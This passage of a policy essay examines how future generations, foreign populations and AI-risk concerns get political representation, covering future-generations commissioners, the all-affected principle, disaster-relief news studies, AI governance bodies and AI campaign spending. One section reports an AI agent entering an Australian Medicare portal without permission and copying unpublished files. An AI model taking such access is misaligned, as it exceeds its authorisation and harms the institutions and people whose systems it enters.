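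Shoham rarely used his power of delay, and only as a private threat. In one case, a law to bring disabled children into ordinary schools passed swiftly after he threatened government representatives with delay. The first children to benefit were already alive. He had agreed to speak for today's children as well as for people not yet born, which made his office easier to defend but made it less clear whom he represented.

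He also tried to avoid deciding what future people should want, and said he aimed to leave them the widest range of choices. Smith replies that people with different religious and political views still disagree about which choices are worth keeping open. Some of the more orthodox politicians in the Knesset already suspected Shoham of promoting a secular future.

When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset left the post empty, although the law required a successor, and in 2010 it abolished the office. According to a review by the Knesset's own research centre, members' main reasons were the expense and the commissioner's authority to interfere in their work. The second reason is a practical example of the problem about authority that Thompson raises in theory. FDSD's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes one member who complained that an outsider had gone beyond supplying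 facts to "determining morally what is good and what is bad".

### Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner

Hungary's office began with a campaign by a non-governmental organisation called Védegylet, or Protect the Future. One of its former members, László Sólyom, became the country's president in 2005. After two failed attempts, parliament passed the law creating the office almost unanimously in 2007. Supporters had agreed to narrow its mandate from justice between generations to the environment, and in return the office got strong powers in that field.

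Parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as commissioner in May 2008. He could investigate complaints, demand confidential information from companies and public bodies, and ask the Constitutional Court to review a law. He could also suspend official decisions that threatened the environment until a review determined whether they were legal. He had 35 staff, mostly lawyers, and an annual budget of 160 million forints. Rose and Hoffmann convert this to just under €1 million, though at the exchange rates of the time it was closer to €600,000.

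In its first eighteen months the office handled 422 complaints, opened 271 investigations and took part in 81 consultations on draft laws. According to a press release from FDSD (2014), Fülöp gave different figures for the same period in a speech, citing more than 1,000 complaints and over 50 draft laws. His complaints figure may have been higher because he counted everything the office had received.

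The office stopped a change to the plan for one Budapest district that would have covered more open ground and increased pollution. It also got a factory to comply with noise limits. Fülöp never suspended an official decision. Smith's interview for his article suggests that Fülöp thought his staff was too small to sustain such an action, and that a watchdog who used this power would start to govern.

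Complaints gave Fülöp a way to choose his work without imposing his own vision of the future, but they came from living people who wanted relief for themselves. His office argued that protecting the environment of the living largely protects their descendants too. That is often true of polluted air or a paved-over park. Relying on complaints doesn't help much with a danger that will do no harm for eighty years, since nobody has a reason to complain yet.

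Viktor Orbán's coalition won a two-thirds majority in 2010. In the constitutional changes of 2011, it placed the office under the general human rights commissioner, and the office's head now needs the commissioner's agreement to open an investigation or issue an opinion. Fülöp, who had also clashed with a wealthy supporter of the government, resigned in September 2012. Smith writes that he completed a full term, but Rose and Hoffmann write that he served a little over four years of a planned six.

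The law had required a two-thirds vote to dismiss the commissioner. This would have protected the commissioner from an ordinary government, but not from one with enough votes to rewrite the constitution.

### Wales and Malta

The Welsh office has less power and has lasted longer. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires most public bodies to set long-term objectives and take all reasonable steps to meet them. The Future Generations Commissioner advises and monitors these bodies but has no special power to delay a bill or suspend a decision. A body that receives a recommendation from the commissioner must follow it or publish its reasons for doing something else.

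Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, when Derek Walker began his own seven-year term. Walker has 27 staff, some of them part-time, and about £1.6 million a year, plus money for particular projects. In the year to March 2025, his office gave advice or support 540 times and examined 2,155 planned measures from 33 public bodies. It also trained 2,400 people. All of them reportedly said they knew more afterwards, but that is weak evidence that they did anything differently.

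Rose and Hoffmann, who draw on the office's annual report, attribute one decision directly to the commissioner's advice: stronger planning requirements that make health departments concentrate on prevention. They also credit Walker with helping the government restart and expand its work on river pollution. These changes are useful, but the office has an interest in claiming credit for them.

The Auditor General for Wales was less favourable in 2025, finding that the Act was influencing longer-term planning and daily decisions but "not driving the system-wide change that was intended" (quoted in Rose and Hoffmann). Some public bodies had given the Act little or no explicit consideration. Healthcare was among the areas still doing too little about prevention, so the commissioner's success with the healthcare planning rules had not yet transformed the service, though newer rules may need more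 time to show results.

Malta shows that an official representative can exist but achieve little. A 2012 law created its Guardian of Future Generations, a committee of five with a secretary and €70,000 a year. The law gives the committee many duties, including auditing whole sectors of the economy. All its members resigned in April 2015 because they felt unable to do the job with so little money, and the government did not fill the committee again until December 2016. The official annual reports often don't mention its activities.

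### Courts and declarations

A court can overrule a government that ignores a commissioner's advice, but only if someone brings a case. Judges may find the link between a dispute and people not yet born too indirect. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, concludes from recent climate cases that courts tend to be more receptive when the plaintiffs include children or young people, whom the courts treat as members of future generations.

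Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a similar approach in its 2021 climate order. It found part of the 2019 climate law unconstitutional because the law allowed such high emissions before 2030 that the country might later have to make drastic cuts that would severely restrict people's freedom. The young complainants could challenge the law because they expected to be alive then. The court did not recognise individual rights for unborn people, but it held that the state has a constitutional duty to protect the conditions of life for them. Parliament responded within months by tightening the 2030 target and moving the climate neutrality date from 2050 to 2045.

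The order had more visible influence than anything the four offices did, and it came before the worst of the harm. But it worked by treating a distant danger as an injury to people who are already alive. A fifteen-year-old plaintiff can plausibly represent people living in the 2050s, but waste that starts to leak in 2300 won't personally affect anyone who could sue today.

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, advised in July 2025 that states have legal duties to protect the climate for present and future generations. It used fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting other rules and did not create a separate right that future people could enforce. The opinion isn't binding in itself, but lawyers can cite it in national courts.

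Governments adopted the UN Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Welsh commissioner's team helped shape the Declaration, which is a political promise that no court can enforce. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had proposed a special envoy for future generations in 2021, but the Declaration did not itself create the post. Since 2024 the European Union has had a commissioner for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport. The commissioner belongs to the EU's executive, and so has better access to decisions than an outside office would have, but less freedom to criticise them.

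### How the offices meet the five conditions

| | Israel | Hungary, to 2011 | Wales | Malta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | One term, 2001–2006 | Independent for under four years | Continuous since 2016 | No members for 20 months |
| Loyalty | Unclear; also served living children | Unclear; relied on living people's complaints | Unclear; also serves today's young | Unclear; shares a duty to the living |
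| Access | Strong in parliament, weaker in government | Strong, though ministries sent some drafts late | Good with public bodies | Weak |
| Influence | Considerable | Considerable in particular cases | Uneven | Little sign of any |
| Timing | Before bills passed | Before some decisions took effect | While public bodies plan | Little record |

It is unclear in every case whether the offices were loyal to future people, because they mostly chose work that helped living and future people alike. That was politically sensible, but an observer can tell whom a proxy serves only when the two groups want different things. Shoham's work on Israel's pension deficits came closer than most to such a conflict, since closing a deficit makes living people pay costs they could have left to their successors. The negotiators in the Kochi experiment faced the conflict more directly, because protecting later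 groups reduced their own pay.

The offices' legal reach also limits what they could do about advanced AI. Israel's law covered technology, so its commissioner could have addressed a bill on AI, but he had a right to information only from public bodies and others under state audit, which excluded most private companies. Fülöp could question companies, but only about the environment. In Wales the duties fall on public bodies, so the commissioner can advise a hospital on its use of AI but cannot make a frontier developer test a model. Technology is not among Walker's five priorities, though his office can still work on it.

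These cases show that future people can get a watchdog through deliberate action, though not through the freedom to combine that Lindblom relies on. Smith calls such offices rare, and most countries leave the work to the groups and courts already described. The cases don't show that a central planner would do better. A planning ministry would answer to the same governments that closed one office and weakened another.

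### Whether effective offices get abolished

Shoham believed that his success had provoked the Knesset. He recalled that the criticism grew as his opinions and media appearances gained influence. He has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, but the members' own complaint about his authority supports it. Their complaint about expense is less convincing, because the office cost about as much as a handful of senior officials.

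Hungary fits the explanation less well. Fülöp had annoyed a powerful supporter of the government, but Smith describes the new constitution as an attempt to remove many of the state's checks and balances, so Orbán's coalition might have weakened the office even if the office had achieved nothing. Smith says a reduced version survived because politicians had begun to present protecting future generations as a nationalist cause.

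Across the four countries, the two offices that could delay decisions lost their independence or closed, and the two that could only advise survived. This pattern proves little, since a random choice of two offices from the four would produce the same pair one time in six. But it is a reason to be cautious about judging such offices by those that are open today. Someone who looked only at Wales and Malta might conclude that representatives of future people never obstruct anyone, when politicians may have removed the ones that did.

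Tremmel would give such offices the right to propose laws instead of the power to delay them. Members of parliament can vote down a proposal without feeling that an outsider has blocked their work. But an office that can only propose laws can do little to stop a harmful bill that already has a majority.

Finland avoids the complaint about outsiders by giving the job to politicians. Its parliament has a Committee for the Future, whose members come from several parties, study long-term scenarios and advise other committees. They have more democratic authority than Shoham had, but they depend on current voters for re-election.

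Smith prefers to keep the office independent and involve the public in its work, particularly through assemblies of randomly chosen citizens who hear evidence and deliberate. The New Zealand policy scholar Jonathan Boston observed that an office for future people makes enemies among those who profit from present policy, while the people with most reason to defend it don't exist yet. Smith wants to solve this problem. A citizens' assembly could give the office living supporters and a wider range of opinions about the future. Howe's office consulted 1,300 people on its first strategic plan, though mostly about broad priorities. But an office that depends on living supporters may prefer causes that please them.

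An office that represents distant generations also has to last. The four offices have worked for about 33 years between them, and two of them lost their powers, a loss rate of about 6 per cent a year. At that rate, an office has a 29 per cent chance of lasting twenty years and about a 0.2 per cent chance of lasting a hundred. Two losses are far too few for a reliable estimate, but even at 1 per cent a year, only about 37 per cent of offices would survive a century. A later parliament can create a new office, and a good law can outlast the commissioner who promoted it. Neither helps if a danger arrives while the post is empty, as Israel's was for four years before the Knesset abolished it.

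## How people in other countries get a hearing

Unlike future people, foreigners can object while a decision is still open, but usually no one in the deciding country has to listen. The agencies in Lindblom's 1959 argument respond to groups of Americans. A farmer in Bangladesh may belong to a strong union, but no American congressman loses votes by ignoring it. Fung and Gray, introducing a collection of essays on the problem, describe outsiders who feel they deserve a say because a decision affects them profoundly. A democracy organised by territory gives them no democratic way to protect their interests.

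### Whether everyone affected should vote

Some democratic theorists would solve this by changing who may vote. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it. Warren's *The All Affected Interests Principle* (2017) attributes the principle's appeal to a basic intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, but adds that it often conflicts with the standard view of who belongs in a democracy.

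The philosopher Robert Goodin gave the best-known defence of the principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He argued that it makes no sense if it covers only the people whom a decision actually affects. Suppose a parliament is deciding whether to dam a river that flows into a neighbouring country. If it builds the dam, the neighbours lose water and should have had a vote. If it rejects the dam, their water supply stays the same and, on this reading, they had no claim to a vote. Nobody could therefore know who was entitled to vote until the votes had been counted.

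Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, therefore extends the principle to possible effects, including everyone who "probably will be affected by any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". Since almost any government could put something on its agenda that affects almost anyone, he concludes that ideally everybody in the world would vote on everything.

Theorists wanted the principle to settle where one democracy's membership should end and another's begin. Critics object mainly that this version can't do so, because a worldwide electorate has no such boundaries. They also ask why votes should be equal if the right to vote depends on having interests at stake, since a person whose house will flood has far more at stake than someone on another continent.

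Goodin answers part of this by arguing that including people with no stake does no harm, because they will vote at random and won't change the result. This holds only if the affected group is large. If a million people each toss a coin, there is about a one-in-six chance that they will favour a proposal by more than a thousand votes, enough to defeat a village of a thousand people who all oppose it. If six billion people tossed coins, a town of 10,000 unanimous opponents would win only about 55 per cent of the time. In practice many people without a stake would stay at home, but the town would still depend on that.

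Goodin accepts that sovereign states may make a world electorate politically impossible, and that people's limited sympathy for strangers may even make it undesirable. He also allows for protections equivalent to a vote. Lindblom asked for less than a vote, since his 1961 hypothesis required only that an interest be influential somewhere.

### Who speaks for people abroad

A person's own government is the most obvious substitute. It can threaten tariffs or withdraw cooperation, so other governments have some reason to defer to it, at least if it is strong.

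A government may also prefer to keep quiet. Grossman (2024), in *No relief*, argues that leaders of countries that depend on aid sometimes keep foreign humanitarian help from their own citizens to protect their reputation with powerful donors. Asking for help after a slow disaster, such as a drought, makes a government look incompetent because it exposes an earlier failure. A government with full diplomatic access can therefore have a reason not to use it to get help for people in a drought.

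Emigrants and their descendants can often vote in the country that makes the decision, which people back home cannot do. But they may have left decades ago, or have fled from one side of a conflict, so their loyalty to the whole population is uncertain. Aid and human rights groups can speak for people who have no emigrants there. These groups depend on donors, as the American citizen groups in Walker's survey depended on patrons, and donors rarely pay for work on a danger they haven't heard of.

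Foreign companies and governments can also hire lobbyists. The press can alert voters and officials to a foreign problem, and governments can complain to international bodies. Researchers have measured how much news coverage and foreign lobbying influence American policy.

### What television did for disaster victims

Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief*, examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. They tested whether American television coverage made relief more likely from the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, which is usually the first American agency to arrive. The office responded to 19 per cent of the disasters, and the main networks' evening news covered roughly one in ten.

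Severe disasters attract both news coverage and aid, so simply comparing the aid given to covered and uncovered disasters would be misleading. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked for events that kept disasters off the news without affecting how much help the victims needed. They give the example of two storms in India. One killed 250 people when there was little other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid. About a year later, another storm killed 278 people on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks did not cover that storm, and its victims got no American government relief.

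They measured competing news in two ways across the whole sample. One measure was whether the Olympic Games were on. The other, which they called news pressure, was the number of minutes a typical broadcast spent on its top three items, averaged over the forty days after the disaster.

A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. When the top three news items took up an extra 2.4 minutes, a disaster was 4 points less likely to be covered and 3 points less likely to receive relief.

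Eisensee and Strömberg also expressed the effect in deaths. In their estimates, each extra minute of news pressure lowered the chance of relief by 0.78 points, and each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of the number killed increased it by 4.42 points. The quietest and busiest periods differed by 9.77 minutes. To have the same chance of relief in the busiest period as in the quietest, a disaster therefore had to kill more people by a factor of

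*e*^(0.0078 × 9.77 ÷ 0.0442) ≈ 5.6.

The corresponding factor for the Olympics was about three.

Most disasters were either too large to ignore or too small to qualify for relief, so news coverage did not affect whether they received it. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg thought that coverage raised the chance of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points. For borderline disasters, which reached the news only on quiet days, their main estimate was 68 points. That estimate has a standard error of 25, so a conventional 95 per cent interval runs from 19 points to above 100, the maximum possible. The size of the effect is therefore much less certain than its direction.

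A huge event such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 might have reduced relief by distracting officials directly, rather than through television coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg tested this by removing the third of cases in each year with the highest news pressure. In the remaining cases, officials seem unlikely to have declared a disaster because the news was dull. The estimated effect of coverage stayed about the same but became less precise. Political disputes over some Olympics could also have occupied officials, but when Eisensee and Strömberg left out the summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, relief still fell just as much during the others. They could not tell whether coverage worked by prompting citizens to lobby, giving politicians a chance to look good, or leading officials to think the public cared.

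Coverage also favoured some victims over others. An African disaster had to kill about 45 times as many people as a similar one in Europe to have the same chance of appearing on American television, and a food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 people for each person killed by a volcano. The United States nevertheless gave relief in 30 per cent of droughts, compared with 21 per cent of earthquakes. Droughts were much larger on average, but their higher rate of relief also suggests that officials did not rely on television alone.

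The networks have since lost much of their dominance, but news coverage still favours sudden events. Fetzer and Garg (2025) analysed 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received disproportionate coverage abroad, while floods, droughts and extreme temperatures received less. The leaders in Grossman's study are also reluctant to report slow disasters, so drought victims may lose two of their substitutes at once, foreign coverage and leaders' reports.

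The press has influence on behalf of people abroad, but it is an unreliable watchdog because the help they receive depends partly on unrelated events in the donor country. Disaster relief is also an easy test, since it costs the donor little and few Americans oppose it. A foreign population that wants an American company to change a profitable product needs more than a few minutes of coverage on the evening news.

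### Foreign lobbies and American tariffs

Tariffs are a harder test because foreigners face organised opponents. American producers want protection from imports and have good reason to pay for a campaign. American shoppers lose from the tariff, but each loses too little to organise, as Olson explained. Foreign exporters lose a great deal and can afford lobbyists.

Gawande, Krishna and Robbins (2006), in *Foreign Lobbies and U.S. Trade Policy*, used new data on foreign political activity in the United States to test whether that lobbying works. Tariffs and other trade barriers, such as quotas, were lower in industries with more foreign lobbying. The relationship held when the researchers allowed for many other influences on trade policy. But foreign firms may lobby hardest where they expect to win, so comparing industries can't fully separate cause from effect.

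Foreign lobbying may make Americans better off if American lobbies would otherwise obtain tariffs that harm the country as a whole. Gawande and colleagues make this point against the common assumption that foreign influence must be harmful. Their point fits Lindblom's theory very well, since foreign exporters protect American shoppers without meaning to.

But exporters are as concentrated and well funded as the five firms in Olson's problem. Their success shows that a foreign interest can influence Washington if it has money and something to sell there. It shows very little about whether people would get a hearing if they live near a foreign factory, or if their government runs an old website that an American AI agent can enter.

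### International bodies and advanced AI

A few governments wrote most of the early international commitments on AI. For its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven leading non-UN initiatives, including declarations by the G7 and by AI safety summits. It found that 118 countries, about 61 per cent of the UN's members, were party to none of them. That count slightly overstates the exclusion because it left out the UN's own agreements. It is also two years old and predates the UN's creation of two bodies in which every region takes part.

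The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who come from every region, serve for three years and are independent of governments and companies, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), and plans a full one for 2027. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of UN member states, first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

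The panel's role is scientific, not regulatory, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, so it can't order a company to hand over documents or delay a model. But it can give a small country's negotiators an assessment their own government could not afford to produce. The panel says most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the newest models. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. Many developing countries therefore depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit, according to the summary of the finding in WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026).

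Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that governments will use the panel's assessments only if these take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. The example of climate science suggests that a panel can meet both needs. But the climate panel reports on changes that build up over decades, and the AI panel has warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

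The European Union has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers sell. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a serious risk and take the model off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has not yet carried out these threats, so they may influence companies less than the figures suggest. The Union has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

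People elsewhere may benefit if a company makes a model safer for Europe and sells the same version everywhere, but they have no claim to this benefit, and the company may release a different version abroad. Companies report serious incidents under the Act to European authorities, not to the government of the country where the harm occurred. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so it is much less certain to cover an experimental model inside an American laboratory.

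The United States and China can influence the laboratories directly. On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on very advanced systems, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Everyone else would gain too if the two governments prevented a catastrophe, but other countries are not part of the dialogue. The two participants may reasonably worry most about accidents that could lead to war between them, so it is unclear whether the channel would cover an incident such as an American AI agent entering a computer in Kenya.

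Roughly three-quarters of the world's people live outside the United States, China and the European Union. Some, such as Indians and Brazilians, have governments that can bargain with companies that want access to their markets. Others live in the many smaller countries whose only recourse is the UN bodies, which cannot compel a company to do anything.

Access to the most capable models is also uneven. In September 2026 OpenAI restricted the full hacking abilities of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). At least one foreign government got access. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). The test gave the British government early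 knowledge of a danger, but testing a model is different from using it to find weaknesses in hospitals and power stations. OpenAI planned to widen access later. In the meantime, ordinary foreign operators had the public version, which refuses advanced cyber requests. These refusals make misuse harder, but they may also leave the people defending an old government website with weaker tools than the developer whose agent gets into it.

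### The Medicare portal

When the UN panel published its preliminary report, nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government knew that an OpenAI agent had opened the government's non-public files thirteen days earlier.

OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research public spending on medicines. When the agent couldn't get some of the data, it entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without permission. It copied unpublished statistics and internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the government also believed that no personal data had been involved.

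The government later gave parliament almost a hundred pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the timeline. Its times are in Australian Eastern time, ten hours ahead of UTC, so the breach falls on 19 June in the table but on 18 June in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
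| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary committee | 109 |

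Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) gives 11 August as the date OpenAI discovered the problem, which may be the same day in American time.

For most of the 92 days before the Prime Minister's office heard what OpenAI's agent had done, the company did not know either. For another 29 days, OpenAI knew but did not tell Australia. The last nine days were the government's own delay. OpenAI had written to an address where members of the public report security flaws, which staff checked once a day.

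OpenAI had better ways to reach the Australian government. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released an email from May 2025 about a meeting for OpenAI's chief strategy officer. The industry department, DISR (2026), released another in which OpenAI told it in advance about the company's new Australian office and offered the minister a chance to comment. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company sent its email, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards*, a page on the aggregator Head Topics.

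Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September and raised it at the UN General Assembly, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force. The messages given to parliament show that government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The Australian government represented its people vigorously once it acted, but it also had an interest in managing the news.

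On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney. Altman had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Kwon apologised and called the company's response "not good enough". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that, when asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen a technical problem and wanted to contact technical people. They had also wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said the company would now notify victims even with partial information, and that it had reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours.

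Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. This matters more than the apology, because the injured party depended on the company that had injured it for whether and when it could be heard. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. No Australian law had required it to tell anyone. Companies alone decided whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*.

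Australia then began to create a stronger watchdog. In November the government accepted every recommendation of an urgent review. It plans to make companies report such incidents promptly and to set up a regulator that can test models and impose penalties. It will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Infobae points out that the announcement gave no deadlines or amounts and did not define when a model counts as out of control. The legislation is not due until 2027. OpenAI is unlikely to face a penalty for the June breach. According to Head Topics, the Australian Federal Police told parliament that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

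Lindblom could reasonably cite this outcome as support for his claim. A neglected interest gained a defender, the injured party used publicity and parliament to extract concessions, and other Australians will benefit. This worked because the harm was small. If the agent had published patients' medical records, the hearing would have come more than three months after publication and the new law even later, and neither could have made the records private again.

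### What a poorer country could have done

Australia has a cybersecurity centre that works around the clock, and its staff still needed OpenAI's email to find the problem. A health ministry with two computer technicians would probably have missed the breach too. It would also have been less likely to confirm the weakness within five days, and perhaps less likely to have a security address that anyone read.

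The difference would have grown after the email. Kwon flew to Sydney because OpenAI wanted to do business in Australia. The company had told the industry department that Australia, India and Brazil were its three priority countries for the next round of international investment. India and Brazil are far poorer per head than Australia, so leverage seems to depend more on market size than on income. A small poor country has neither, and its parliament could invite an executive of a foreign company but could hardly make one come.

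Even Australia's government had mixed feelings about using its leverage, because it wanted American AI companies to invest. Marles said that Australia could not run away from the technology. Lindblom's argument about the privileged position of business applies more strongly across borders, because a company can choose among many countries while each government can offer only its own market. A poor state that hopes for a data centre or cheap AI access for its schools has more reason to stay quiet about a breach. The leaders Grossman describes, who hide a drought to protect their reputation with donors, might well also hide the fact that a ministry had been hacked.

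Such a state could still have raised the matter at the General Assembly, as Albanese did, since every member can speak there, but the press might not have reported it. The evidence on disasters suggests that foreign editors would have paid more attention to Australia, though a hacked website is too different from a flood for the figures to apply. The state could also have asked the American government to act, but it would have had nothing to offer in exchange unless Washington already wanted something from it.

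Joining with others would have been more promising. The 134 developing countries that Oweke represented already negotiate together on AI at the UN, and they could demand that developers notify every affected government, not just those with a regulator. A shared contact point with a few specialists, who could confirm a report and forward it to the right ministry, would cost each member very little. It could not make a company search its records, but once OpenAI has searched billions of training and evaluation runs for breaches, it can tell a poor country about a breach with just an email. A group of governments could also publicly ask which of their ministries were on the list of more than a hundred organisations.

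Small states may also gain from Australia's law if it makes companies monitor their agents more closely everywhere. How much they gain will depend on details the Australian government has yet to settle, such as whether developers must report breaches that happen outside Australia.

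## Who speaks for reducing catastrophic AI risk

At least one campaign to reduce catastrophic AI risk in the United States is not short of money, as Olson's account of diffuse interests would lead us to expect it to be. Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards on AI, spent more than $63 million on the November 2026 midterm elections by its own count, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its main opponent spent at least $54 million. Public First campaigns on AI in general, so only part of its spending can have gone to warnings about catastrophe. One of its major backers is Anthropic, a frontier developer and therefore one of the companies Public First ought to watch.

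### Who might be watching

Public First can buy advertisements but has no right to look inside an AI laboratory, and most of the people who can look inside one lack the power to give it orders.

| Actor | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy groups | Fund campaigns, lobby, publicise dangers | Need donors; can't inspect a model |
| Independent evaluators | Test models, investigate incidents | Need the developer's permission |
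| Government testing institutes | Test models, sometimes before release | Rely largely on developers' cooperation |
| Academic researchers | Publish evidence and send it to regulators | Often see a model only after its release |
| Developers' own staff | See a new model first | Work for the company they would have to criticise |
| Insurers | Refuse cover or demand precautions | Lose no more than the policy's limit |
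| Legislators | Pass binding laws | Need a majority, and usually 60 votes in the US Senate |

Insurers have some incentive to reduce AI risk because they lose money when a client is careless, but policy limits give them less reason to prevent the worst accidents. Suppose a developer has a policy that pays up to $1 billion, and there is a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The insurer's expected loss is $10 million, and everyone else's is almost $10 billion. An insurer that considered only its own losses would spend at most $10 million on preventing the accident, a thousandth of what prevention is worth to society.

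### Two camps and their money

The two networks that fought over AI in the midterms both use super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave another $25 million.

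Public First appeared a few months later to counter it. Anthropic has given the network's non-profit arm $40 million in two equal gifts, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic stipulated that its gifts must not pay for election campaigns. This separates the company from any particular candidate but not from the network, because if Anthropic's gift covers salaries and research, other donors' money can go to advertisements.

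The totals are hard to compare. Public First's $63 million and Leading the Future's $54 million add up to $117 million, while a tracker that Stan cites found only $79 million of AI money across 68 House and Senate seats. The larger figures may include state races and general advertising. Transfers between committees can also inflate a total. By 14 October, Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.16 million, but $47 million of that went to other committees. Adding those committees' spending to its own would count the same dollars twice.

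Anthropic has funded a campaign to regulate developers like itself, perhaps because it believes, as Amodei has often argued, that the technology is dangerous and that no company can make it safe alone. It may also expect rules that it already meets to cost its rivals more. Either motive would lead to the same donation, so an observer can't infer from the donation which one matters more. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic, along with OpenAI and the two companies' wealthy investors, in a small group that had given more than $180 million to political committees before the election.

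Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, said that all the money is on the side of no regulation and no accountability, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with Public First's spending, unless he discounts any group that a developer helps to fund.

He was talking about lobbying, where companies do dominate the published figures. From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each. These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a campaigning organisation, put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to companies' use of different accounting rules. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports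 that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter.

Anthropic spent about $5.6 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 and OpenAI about $3.8 million, after adding the first-half figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. But Anthropic gave Public First's non-profit seven times what it spent on lobbying, so lobbying records omit most of its political spending.

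Lobbying records also list subjects without the positions taken on them. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, OpenAI raised safety oversight, cybersecurity tests of frontier models, and antitrust protection for sharing information. Antitrust protection could let rivals warn one another about a dangerous result or agree to slow down, but it could also help them limit competition. The same register entry would cover all three uses.

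### What the campaign money achieved

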